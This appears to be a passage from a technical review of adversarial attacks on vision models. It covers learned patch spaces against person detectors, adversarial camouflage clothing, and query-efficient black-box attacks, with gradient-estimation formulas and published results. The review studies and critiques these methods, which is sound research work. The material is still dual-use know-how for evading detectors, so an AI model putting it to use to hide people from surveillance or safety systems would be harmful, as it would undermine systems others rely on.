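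Bayer and colleagues' explanation is that a space learned from two patches can produce little except near-copies of them. Both patches are complete, carefully trained attacks, so almost any point the search reaches gives a fairly good patch. If a space with the same number of dimensions is learned from 375 patches, it captures broad differences across the set but blurs the details of each patch.

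### Curved spaces learned from the same patches

PCA only adds patterns together, so its spaces are flat. If good patches lie on a curved surface, a flat space may need many more dimensions to cover it. To test this, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, trained two autoencoders on the same 375 patches. An autoencoder uses one network to compress a patch into a code, here only two numbers, and another to expand the code back into a patch. The second autoencoder, a conditional variational one, also receives the combination of settings used to train the patch, and its training spreads the codes out regularly so that randomly chosen codes give plausible patches.

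In a journal version, Bayer and colleagues (2025) added Isomap and locally linear embedding, which arrange the patches based on their near neighbours. Neither method converts coordinates back to pixels, so the researchers fitted a separate regression to do this. The table gives the stricter detection score for the YOLOv7 model they had trained the patches on.

| Patches | Numbers describing each patch | Detection score |
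|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.90 |
| Plain grey | 1 | 0.71 |
| PCA | 64 | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder | 2 | 0.55 |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | 2, plus the settings | 0.53 |
| Original | every pixel value | 0.39 |

Isomap and locally linear embedding did worse, with scores between 0.59 and 0.62. (The scores are not comparable with those from *Eigenpatches*, where the undisturbed detector scored lower and grey patches did no harm.)

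An autoencoder that described each patch with two numbers produced attacks about as strong as PCA with 64. Patches from all the methods were much weaker than the originals. Bayer and colleagues conclude that the more complex methods have no advantage over PCA, particularly since autoencoders take much longer to train.

Patches that resembled their originals were not always strong attacks. The researchers mapped all the patches so that similar ones were close together. Recreations from one version of Isomap were closest to their originals but had the weakest effect on the detector. The conditional variational autoencoder mostly failed to reproduce individual patches and kept returning a few similar ones, yet its patches were among the strongest. Distances on such maps are only a rough guide to similarity, but the result fits the earlier one with two training patches. A space can be useful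 for attacks if it returns a few good patches, even if it does not represent the variety among the originals.

### Transfer to retrained detectors

Bayer and colleagues wanted to test how well patches from these spaces generalise across detectors and datasets, but every detector they used was the small YOLOv7, either with its published weights or retrained from scratch on one of two photograph collections, INRIA Person or CrowdHuman. They tested the retrained detectors with the 375 original patches and with grey ones, but not with recreated patches. Neither version of the study therefore shows that a learned space improves transfer.

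The detectors retrained without any patches do show how well the originals transfer:

| Weights of the detector | No patch | Grey patches | Original patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Retrained on INRIA Person | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Retrained on CrowdHuman | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On the published weights, the original patches do far more harm than grey ones. When the same architecture is retrained on CrowdHuman, they do only slightly more harm than grey patches, and when it is retrained on INRIA Person, they do less. The patches evidently overfitted to one set of weights, even though they had to work on many people, at many positions and angles.

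PCA is unlikely to fix this. It can remove quirks of a single training run, but all 375 patches come from one detector, so the weaknesses it shares with other models and those peculiar to it both recur from patch to patch. Because PCA looks for recurring patterns, it can't tell the two kinds of weakness apart.

Patches trained on several detectors would provide more information for learning a low-dimensional space. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and Wang (2026) train a single patch on several detectors at once, adjusting how much weight each detector receives. They optimize the pixels freely and do not learn a space of patches. Neither version of the Bayer study learns eigenpatches from the patches of many different detectors, which would combine the two ideas.

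The spaces are more useful for defence. Bayer and colleagues retrained the detector on photographs in which each person had a 25% chance of wearing a patch. They drew new patches from a learned space by choosing coefficients at random. For detectors trained on CrowdHuman, the score on the original patches rose from 0.75 to between 0.80 and 0.89. Training with a single original patch gave 0.84 and training with a set of ten gave 0.88, so sampling was hardly necessary. On photographs without patches, the score fell from 0.91 to between 0.70 and 0.79. Reducing the chance of a patch to 5% avoided most of this loss.

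The retrained detectors often did better with patches than without them. For example, the one trained on ten original patches scored 0.88 when people wore patches and 0.74 when they did not. In training, patches appeared only on people, so the detector had learned to treat a patch as a sign of a person, as the researchers recognise, and this explains part of the gain. The test also used only old patches, which had done little more harm than plain grey ones to the detector retrained on CrowdHuman without any patches. A stricter test would train new patches against the defended detector.

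### Varying the code of an image generator

Spaces learned from photographs don't require any earlier attacks. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes. Its layers turn a short random code into an image, and the attacker changes the numbers in one internal layer. The patch is G(h + δ), where h is the numbers in that layer, δ is the change to them and G is the rest of the generator. The attacker pastes it into random images at random positions, as Brown and colleagues did, and adjusts δ until a classifier predicts the chosen class.

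Searching for patches through a generator need not reduce the number of free parameters. By default, the patches covered a sixteenth of the image, or about 9,400 values at 224 by 224 pixels, and a layer inside a large generator can have more values than that. The generator mainly affects which patches the search can easily find, much as adding up several resolutions makes coarse patterns easier to find.

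Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of their method in attacks on a ResNet50, including a purely pixel-based one equivalent to that of Brown and colleagues. All versions used the same random transformations and penalty on fine detail, and the pixel-based patches started from generated pictures, but they were still the least effective. The comparison covers 250 patches per version, limited to patches that the classifier did not recognise as the chosen class when shown alone. This rule would exclude many of the successful patches from Brown and colleagues' method, which often works by producing what the network classifies as a very conspicuous toaster. The result therefore applies to disguised patches used against a known model.

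The generated patches often contained recognisable things, and Casper and colleagues tested whether these fooled the network. One patch meant to make the network classify bees as flies showed coloured circles, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. This changed the network's classification from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. They also printed ten of their best patches and photographed each beside nine objects. The network's average confidence in the target class was 0.31, more than half its average when the patches were added digitally.

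To test transfer, they trained patches on seven classifiers together and tried them on an ordinary ResNet50 that was not among the seven. Many patches failed, but what they call a sizable fraction reached an average confidence above 0.1 in the chosen class. They did not test pixel-based patches this way, so the generator's contribution is unknown. Two of the seven training classifiers were also adversarially trained ResNet50s, which share the tested model's architecture, and training on an ensemble can improve transfer without any generator.

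Most newer work uses diffusion models instead of generators like BigGAN. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes several attacks that change the internal code of such a model to produce patches against detectors. One of them averages over random views so that the patch also works in print. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), a second network produces a change to add to the code of an existing image, and the model's decoder turns the result into a patch. A penalty keeps the change small, because the patch stops looking natural if its code is too far from those of real pictures.

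There is still little evidence that generators help attacks transfer between models. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) reports that natural-looking patches optimised on two small YOLO detectors also worked well on a third, but all three belong to the same family. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) points to a weakness that generator-based attacks share with pixel-based ones, which is that many follow the gradient of a surrogate model, and this may lead in the wrong direction for the target. Even a natural-looking patch from a generator can exploit a feature that only the surrogate uses.

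### When the best patch lies outside the space

A generator can produce only some patches, which form its range. If the strongest patch is outside that range, no search over the code will find it. Casper and colleagues say that the quality of the generator ultimately limits their attack.

The earlier calculation for a mix of fixed patterns also applies here, with U replaced by a matrix J of the rates at which each pixel value changes with each number in the code. If the pixel gradient is perpendicular to every column of J, the search over the code stops, although a search over pixels could continue. Unlike U, J changes as the code changes, so a search from another starting point may get further.

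Plain grey patches are an extreme example, with the shade as their only parameter. Bayer and colleagues tried eleven shades from black to white. On the published weights, patches with free pixels lowered the score to 0.39, while every grey patch left it close to 0.71, so no optimiser could close that gap by choosing a better shade.

A generator's limits reduce transfer only if the patterns it cannot produce would have worked on the target model. Casper and colleagues found more fine detail and fewer coherent objects in the pixel-based patches than in the generated ones. If fine detail mainly exploits the surrogate's peculiarities, patches from a generator that cannot produce it will be weaker on the surrogate but nearly as strong on other models. But Sharma and colleagues found that removing high frequencies slightly reduced transfer between ordinary classifiers, so some fine detail does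 transfer. An attacker can recover it by starting from a generated patch and optimizing its pixels directly, which makes every pixel value a free parameter again.

### Information that the parameter count leaves out

An attacker who builds a 50 by 50 patch from 20 eigenpatches searches over 20 dimensions, but also needs the average patch and the eigenpatches themselves, which contain 21 × 7,500 = 157,500 stored values. That is more than the 150,528 free values of a full-resolution perturbation. The stored values were computed from 375 patches, each of which Bayer and colleagues trained for 100 or 125 passes through a collection of 585 photographs. During this training, which precedes any search for coefficients, the detector processed almost 23 million patched photographs.

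*CBA* (2023), a study of attacks on detectors for aerial photographs, compares training a patch to training a network, with the patch's pixels in place of the network's weights. On this view, a patch learns from both the training images and the model under attack. Patches trained on different versions of the YOLOv5 detector looked alike. A patch trained on the older and weaker YOLOv2 transferred poorly, and the researchers suggest that it could learn too little from such a model. Eigenpatches are derived from trained patches, so they carry over what those patches learned.

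Whether the stored values should count depends on the question. For generalisation to new images, counting the coefficients alone is enough if the attacker fits them to images that were not used to learn the space. The earlier guarantee then applies as it would to 20 arbitrary patterns, because the space was fixed before those images were used. If the attacker fits the coefficients to the same images that were used to learn the space, counting only the 20 coefficients no longer gives the guarantee.

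The small number of free parameters offers no such assurance for new models, since the space and the coefficients may both come from a single detector. A space learned from many detectors may well improve transfer, but the improvement would be due to the additional models. An attacker could perhaps gain as much by averaging the gradients of the same detectors and leaving every pixel free.

The image generator BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, as were the classifiers that Casper and colleagues attacked, so its space contains the objects and textures that any ImageNet classifier has learned to recognise. A patch from this space could transfer between these classifiers because it shows something they have all learned to recognise, regardless of how many free parameters it has. Some versions of the method also use adversarially trained classifiers to keep the patch disguised, which adds information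 from further models.

A hand-written rule avoids most of this problem. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) fills a square of 256 by 256 pixels with patches of flat colour, like military camouflage. The attacker places 256 points in the square, each with a fixed colour from a chosen palette, and every pixel takes the colour of the nearest point. Only the points' positions can change, so 512 numbers determine all 196,608 colour values. The rule blends colours very slightly at the borders, because with sharp borders a tiny movement of a point would usually change no pixel and the gradient would be zero. The palette is the only stored information, and repainting a finished pattern in another palette removed almost all of its effect.

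The researchers trained these patterns on one detector, YOLOv10b, and compared them with random patterns in the same colours. The trained patterns lowered average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 as ordinary patches on people in photographs, but by 0.32 to 0.43 as clothing on computer-generated people. The clothing patterns also lowered average precision on other detectors from four generations of the YOLO family, by about 0.37 on average and by 0.18 to 0.51 depending on the model. The study includes no clothing with freely chosen pixels, so we can't tell from it whether the low parameter count helped.

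The researchers put patterns trained as ordinary patches onto the clothing, with the same area and 512 parameters as the patterns trained as clothing. Against new backgrounds, the patterns trained as patches lowered precision by only 0.06 to 0.08, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 for those trained as clothing. The researchers suggest that the smaller set of photographs used for the ordinary patches offered too little variety.

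## Query attacks: how dimension sets the cost

An attacker with access to a model's gradients can compute how the loss responds to all 150,528 pixel values in one backward pass. An attacker who sees only the outputs must estimate this from queries, and testing each pixel value separately would take more than 150,000 queries per gradient. Query attacks therefore use a rough estimate, whose accuracy depends on the search dimension and on which directions the attacker searches.

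### Estimating a gradient from random probes

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current image. The method of Ilyas and colleagues, known as natural evolution strategies (NES), in essence estimates g by comparing the model's outputs on either side of the image along random directions, or probes. If a probe u has length 1 and the two points lie a small distance h from the image, the difference in loss divided by 2h is close to u·g, the slope of the loss along u. The estimate from q probes is the sum of the probes, each multiplied by its slope:

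ĝ = (u₁·g)u₁ + … + (u_q·g)u_q.

A common measure of the estimate's quality is the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses it because a higher cosine means faster progress. A small step of length α along ĝ raises the loss by about α‖g‖ times the cosine.

Suppose the probes are at right angles to one another. Then ĝ·g and ‖ĝ‖² both equal the sum of the squared slopes, Σ(uᵢ·g)², so the cosine is

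ĝ·g / (‖ĝ‖‖g‖) = √(Σ(uᵢ·g)²) / ‖g‖.

The squared cosine is therefore the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the directions the attacker probed.

Now suppose the attacker draws all the probes from a subspace of k dimensions that contains a share s of the gradient's squared length. As with the random subspaces of white-box attacks, each of k perpendicular directions in it holds 1/k of that share on average. The q probes together hold q/k of it, which gives

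cosine ≈ √(s·q/k).

With 100 probes, the results for a 224 by 224 image are:

| Search space | Dimensions (k) | Share of squared gradient length (s) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 150,528 | 100% | 0.026 |
| Well-chosen subspace | 1,500 | 30% | 0.14 |
| Random subspace | 1,500 | 1% | 0.026 |

The random subspace is no better than the full space because it has 1% of the dimensions but also only 1% of the squared gradient length, so k cancels out of the formula. At full resolution, the attacker would need about 3,000 probes to do as well as with 100 in the well-chosen subspace. This 30-fold reduction is the subspace's share of the squared gradient length (30%) divided by its share of the dimensions (1%).

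The well-chosen subspace also limits the cosine, which stops rising at √s, or 0.55, after 1,500 perpendicular probes. Dohmatob and colleagues used this limiting alignment to define viable subspaces.

Real attacks usually draw their probes independently, so the probes overlap slightly. This changes q/k in the formula to about q/(q + k), which barely matters while q is much smaller than k. Attackers also spread their queries over many steps. If the loss were linear, the finished perturbation would still have about the same cosine as a single estimate that used all the probes, because the errors of separate steps are nearly perpendicular and partly cancel.

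*Subspace Attack* (2019) tried random subspaces on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 2,000 queries, and found that they were of limited help. It then used the gradients of surrogate models as search directions. In the earlier linear example of transfer, the surrogate's gradient had a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, so one probe along it gives an estimate with a cosine of 0.1. By the formula, random probing at full resolution would need about 1,500 probes to do as well. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) also uses a surrogate's gradient to guide the estimate.

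### When the model returns only a label

Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, present qFool, which estimates the gradient from labels alone. The attacker adds random noise to the image until the label changes, then uses a binary search to find a point on the decision boundary. The attacker then adds many small random vectors to that point, one at a time, and gives each vector a weight of +1 if the resulting label is wrong or −1 if it is the original label. In the weighted sum, the components along the boundary tend to cancel out, which leaves the direction that crosses it. The attacker moves the original image in this direction until its label changes.

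An attacker who sees only labels learns the sign of each slope but not its size. Slopes along random directions follow a bell curve, so ignoring their sizes multiplies the cosine by √(2/π), or about 0.8. Only about 57% more probes make up for the loss. Signs alone work less well when some probes are much better than others, so *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* measures the slopes along surrogate gradients more precisely than those along random vectors.

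With 10,000 queries at full resolution, the formula predicts a cosine of about 0.2, and so a perturbation about five times as long as the shortest possible one. On VGG-19, qFool's perturbations were about 6.5 times as long as those of DeepFool, a white-box attack that needs only about 20 gradients. On a ResNet-50, they were about 25 times as long. The formula seems to underestimate these lengths, perhaps because the boundary curves between the point where qFool estimates the gradient and the point where the perturbation crosses the boundary.

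Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also drew the random vectors from the lowest 75 by 75 DCT frequencies, about 11% of the total for a 224 by 224 image. With the same number of queries, this shortened the perturbation by about 27% on VGG-19, 37% on the ResNet-50 and 15% on an Inception network. By the square-root formula, achieving the same reductions without restricting the frequencies would take between 1.4 and 2.5 times as many queries. They chose 75 using a separate set of images, on which 70 to 90 frequencies per side worked best. Using fewer frequencies leaves out too much of the gradient, while using more wastes probes on directions that contain little of it.

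### Low-frequency search

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, which first appeared in 2018, applied the same restriction to two existing attacks on a ResNet-50. The first, the boundary attack, uses only the model's predicted labels. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model gets wrong and takes random steps towards the original, keeping those that leave the label wrong. The second, a targeted NES attack, uses the model's scores.

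| Attack | Median queries, all frequencies | Median queries, low frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, untargeted | 4,020 | 1,128 |
| NES, targeted | 22,389 | 12,444 |

The targeted attack's success rate also rose, from 94.7% to 98.6%, with nearly the same average L2 norm.

A white-box test in the same study indicates roughly how much of the gradient lies in the low frequencies. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image with a mean squared error of 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ when it could change all frequencies. When it could change only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 2,352 free parameters, it still succeeded on every image, but the error rose to 6.94 × 10⁻⁵. If the loss were linear, the error would grow by a factor of 1/s, so this subspace would hold about 40% of the squared gradient length in less than 2% of the dimensions. The formula would then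 predict a 26-fold reduction in queries.

The measured savings are much smaller, at 3.6-fold and 1.8-fold. The NES attack kept half the frequencies in each direction, or a quarter of the dimensions, so its saving could not have exceeded fourfold. The boundary attack tried several frequency limits in parallel for each image and used queries on runs it later abandoned. However, the low-frequency version made one query per step where the original made two, so half of the saving may be unrelated to frequency.

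The boundary attack did not follow the formula over time either. In the experiment, larger subspaces progressed faster at first and then stalled, while smaller ones started slowly but eventually found smaller perturbations. The formula would suggest that a smaller subspace progresses quickly at first and then reaches its limit. It describes the boundary attack only roughly, because the attack accepts or rejects random steps without estimating a gradient.

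Low frequencies helped most against models protected by JPEG compression or reduced colour depth. Against these models, the ordinary boundary attack made no progress in 30,000 queries, while the low-frequency version reduced the mean squared error to about 0.001. Both defences probably remove much of the fine noise before it reaches the network, so the attacker learns almost nothing from queries that use such noise.

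### Spaces learned from other models

An attacker who has a surrogate model can learn a search space from it. Huang and Zhang (2019, *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*) trained a network to turn an image into a short code and the code into a perturbation that fools four surrogates. Their attack, TREMBA, then runs NES on the code instead of the pixels. They compared TREMBA with NES at full resolution and with AutoZOOM, which searches the short code of an autoencoder trained only to reproduce photographs.

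The table gives average query counts for untargeted attacks on ImageNet models with an L∞ budget of 0.03125, or about 8/255. If an attack had fewer successes than the best one, its average includes 50,000 queries for each success it fell short by.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 | Adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, every pixel value | 924 | 1,255 | 1,235 | 872 | 26,526 |
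| AutoZOOM | 5,184 | 3,754 | 4,567 | 4,213 | 14,605 |
| TREMBA | 88 | 183 | 172 | 61 | 5,985 |

On the four ordinary models, AutoZOOM needed three to nearly six times as many queries as NES, which searches at full resolution, even though AutoZOOM had far fewer parameters to search. It succeeded on 94% to 96% of images, compared with nearly 100% for NES and TREMBA. The space it searches evidently captures too little of these models' gradients. On the adversarially trained model, AutoZOOM succeeded on 39% of images, compared with 30% for NES and 50% for TREMBA. Huang and Zhang suspect that AutoZOOM's patterns are mostly low-frequency and suit defended models better, which agrees with Sharma and colleagues' findings.

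TREMBA's advantage was even larger in a targeted attack, where it needed 853 to 1,210 queries on the ordinary models and NES needed 10,276 to 14,418. Part of the advantage comes from a better starting point. In the untargeted tests, starting NES from a perturbation that fools the surrogates reduced its average to between 441 and 838 queries, still several times as many as TREMBA needed. Huang and Zhang also varied the dimension of rival methods and concluded that TREMBA's advantage does not come purely from fewer dimensions.

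Shi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Energy Attack*, learn small patterns instead of whole perturbations. They run a white-box attack on a surrogate model, cut the resulting perturbations into small squares and find their principal components, as Bayer and colleagues later did with whole patches. During the attack on the target, they pick a component at random, favouring those that account for more of the variation, and tile it over a square region of the image at full strength. They keep the change if the loss rises. When progress stops, they halve the size of the region.

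With an L∞ budget of 0.05 and components from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Energy Attack fooled four ImageNet models on every image. It took 13 to 91 queries on average for the three convolutional networks, with a median of one, and an average of 125 for a vision transformer. The first query tests a component tiled over almost the whole image, so a single pattern chosen before any feedback was enough for more than half of the images on the convolutional networks. This is closer to transferring a universal perturbation than to searching efficiently. On the transformer, the average was no better than with Square Attack, which uses plain coloured squares and no surrogate.

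Shi and colleagues also found that different models had similar components for small squares, even when the models were trained on different datasets. The similarity vanished as the squares approached the size of a whole image. Models may therefore share local textures but differ in how those textures combine across an image.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues, in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2022), choose new directions for each image. They use the surrogate's internal representation, a list of numbers computed just before the final classification. For each image, they compute the Jacobian of this representation, the matrix of rates at which each number changes with each pixel value. The matrix's leading right singular vectors are the pixel patterns that change the representation most for their length. The attacker subtracts a small amount of each pattern in turn and keeps the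 change if the target's confidence in the correct label falls. Otherwise, the attacker tries adding the pattern. After a round of patterns, the attacker recomputes the matrix at the new image.

With a ResNet-18 as surrogate and a ResNet-50 as target, the eigenvector attack took 518 queries on average. The same procedure took 1,417 queries when it changed single pixel values and 933 when it used DCT patterns. All three versions succeeded on about 99% of images, though the DCT version's perturbations were about 15% shorter than the eigenvector attack's.

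Zhou and colleagues then tested how good the surrogate has to be. They used a copy of a CIFAR-10 target as its own surrogate and set a random share of the copy's weights to zero. The attack needed 88 queries with the copy intact, 195 with 30% of the weights deleted, and 700 with 50% deleted. The DCT search, which uses no surrogate, needed 440. The number of patterns stayed the same while their quality fell, so this is fairly direct evidence that a small set of badly chosen directions is worse than a general-purpose one.

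### Does every gradient lie in a small space?

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier for its learned subspace, argues that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-dimensional. A classifier with C classes computes C scores from the d pixel values, and each of the C rows of its Jacobian J is the gradient of one score. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss computed from the scores is Jᵀv, where v lists how the loss changes with each score. This gradient is a weighted sum of the C rows, so it lies in a space of at most C dimensions. For ImageNet, that is 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528.

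According to the study, the smallest L2 perturbation also lies in the same C-dimensional space if the scores change linearly. It points along the difference between two rows of J, just as the smallest perturbation for a two-class linear classifier points along the weight vector.

The algebra is correct, but it does not provide a small space that an attacker could search. The rows of J change with the image, and they change again after each step of an attack. Two images may have spaces with almost nothing in common. For a single attack, the limit of C dimensions is also weaker than an obvious one. Ten steps of PGD under L2 add up ten gradients, and any ten vectors lie in a space of at most ten dimensions, however many classes there are. (Projection only shortens the sum, although clipping pixel values can change its direction.)

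An attacker who knew the 1,000 rows for the current image could recover the gradient exactly with 1,000 perpendicular probes. But the rows are gradients of the target model, which a query attacker does not have. The attacker needs a space that contains much of the gradient for many images and models, and the argument does not show that such a space exists. Zhou and colleagues avoid the first difficulty by computing a new Jacobian from the surrogate as the image changes.

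The argument also fails for attacks under L∞, which use only the signs of the gradient. For two pixel values with a gradient of (3, 1), the sign step is (1, 1), which is not a multiple of (3, 1). If the entries of a real image's gradient follow a bell curve, about 36% of the squared length of a sign step is perpendicular to the gradient. Most of that perpendicular part probably also lies outside the C-dimensional space.

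The study measured a different kind of rank, based on the singular values of each colour channel of an image, treated as a 224 by 224 matrix. Perturbations made with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's attack changed most of these values very little. About 70% of the relative changes were concentrated around zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on a collection of bird photographs. These results show that single perturbations have a fairly simple row-and-column structure, but not that perturbations for different images lie in a common subspace.

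A perturbation's matrix rank is different from the dimension of the space an attacker searches. A perturbation that changes one pixel has a matrix rank of 1, the lowest possible, yet the single-pixel perturbations together span every dimension of the image. A fixed pattern of random noise normally has a matrix rank of 224, the highest possible, but an attacker who can only make it stronger or weaker searches a space of one dimension.

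The study treats the two ranks as the same thing when it discusses adversarial training. It concludes from the limit of C dimensions that a program could save memory by storing each perturbation as the product of two thin matrices. That requires each perturbation to have a low matrix rank, which the limit does not imply, since even a single gradient can have a matrix rank of 224.

In another test, the researchers rebuilt perturbations from the largest 20% of their singular values and reported that the median L2 norm rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Dropping singular values cannot increase a perturbation's norm, so they must also have enlarged or re-optimised the perturbations, but they do not describe this step. If they enlarged them until they worked again, the small increase would be good evidence of low matrix rank. Even so, a matrix with 20% of its singular values takes about 36% as many numbers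 to specify as a full one.

### The learned subspace and its gains

The attack does not depend on this argument. The researchers computed gradients for about 9,000 images on a reference model, a DenseNet-121. They emphasised the important parts using attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image matters to the model's decision, and trained an autoencoder on the results. Existing query attacks then draw random short codes, and the decoder turns each one into an image-sized probe.

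The experiment tested three attacks that use only the model's output labels, on 100 images per model. The table shows the median L2 norm of the smallest perturbation found, first with ordinary probes and then with the version of the learned probes that uses GradCAM, an attribution method.

| Target model | HopSkipJumpAttack | Sign-Opt | RamBoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 → 1.07 | 5.57 → 1.71 | 1.88 → 1.10 |
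| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 → 1.40 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 2.05 → 1.32 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 2.64 → 0.82 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 2.53 → 1.04 |
| ResNet-34, cars | 2.94 → 2.51 | 3.09 → 2.23 | 2.73 → 1.79 |

The learned probes helped in every case, but by very different amounts. On the bird classifier, they made HopSkipJumpAttack's perturbations 3.2 times shorter. By the square-root formula, this equals about ten times fewer queries, which is close to the measured reduction. The ordinary attack took about 10,000 queries to reduce the classifier's accuracy to 66%, while the attack with learned probes took fewer than 1,000. Learned probes also helped against models trained to resist attacks, and in attacks that use the model's scores.

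The comparison with PCA is evidence against a shared low-dimensional subspace. The researchers ran PCA on gradients from the same images and kept 9,024 components, about 6% of the image's dimensions. Probes from this subspace worked about as well as ordinary full-resolution ones. If the attack sampled the subspace evenly, the formula implies that the subspace held only about 6% of the target's squared gradient length, no more than a random subspace of the same size. The autoencoder did much better. Its decoder can produce useful directions far more often than other directions because it does not have to add fixed patterns in equal measure, and the number of dimensions does not reflect this advantage.

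The learned probes may work largely because of general properties of images. For a bird classifier trained from scratch, ordinary probes gave a median norm of 1.81. An autoencoder trained on gradients from ImageNet photographs reduced this to 0.58, and one trained on gradients from photographs of faces still reduced it to 0.75. Faces and birds share little except the smooth shapes, edges and textures found in most photographs. The study did not compare the learned probes with low-frequency noise, which requires no reference model or training images, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder adds beyond favoring smooth patterns.
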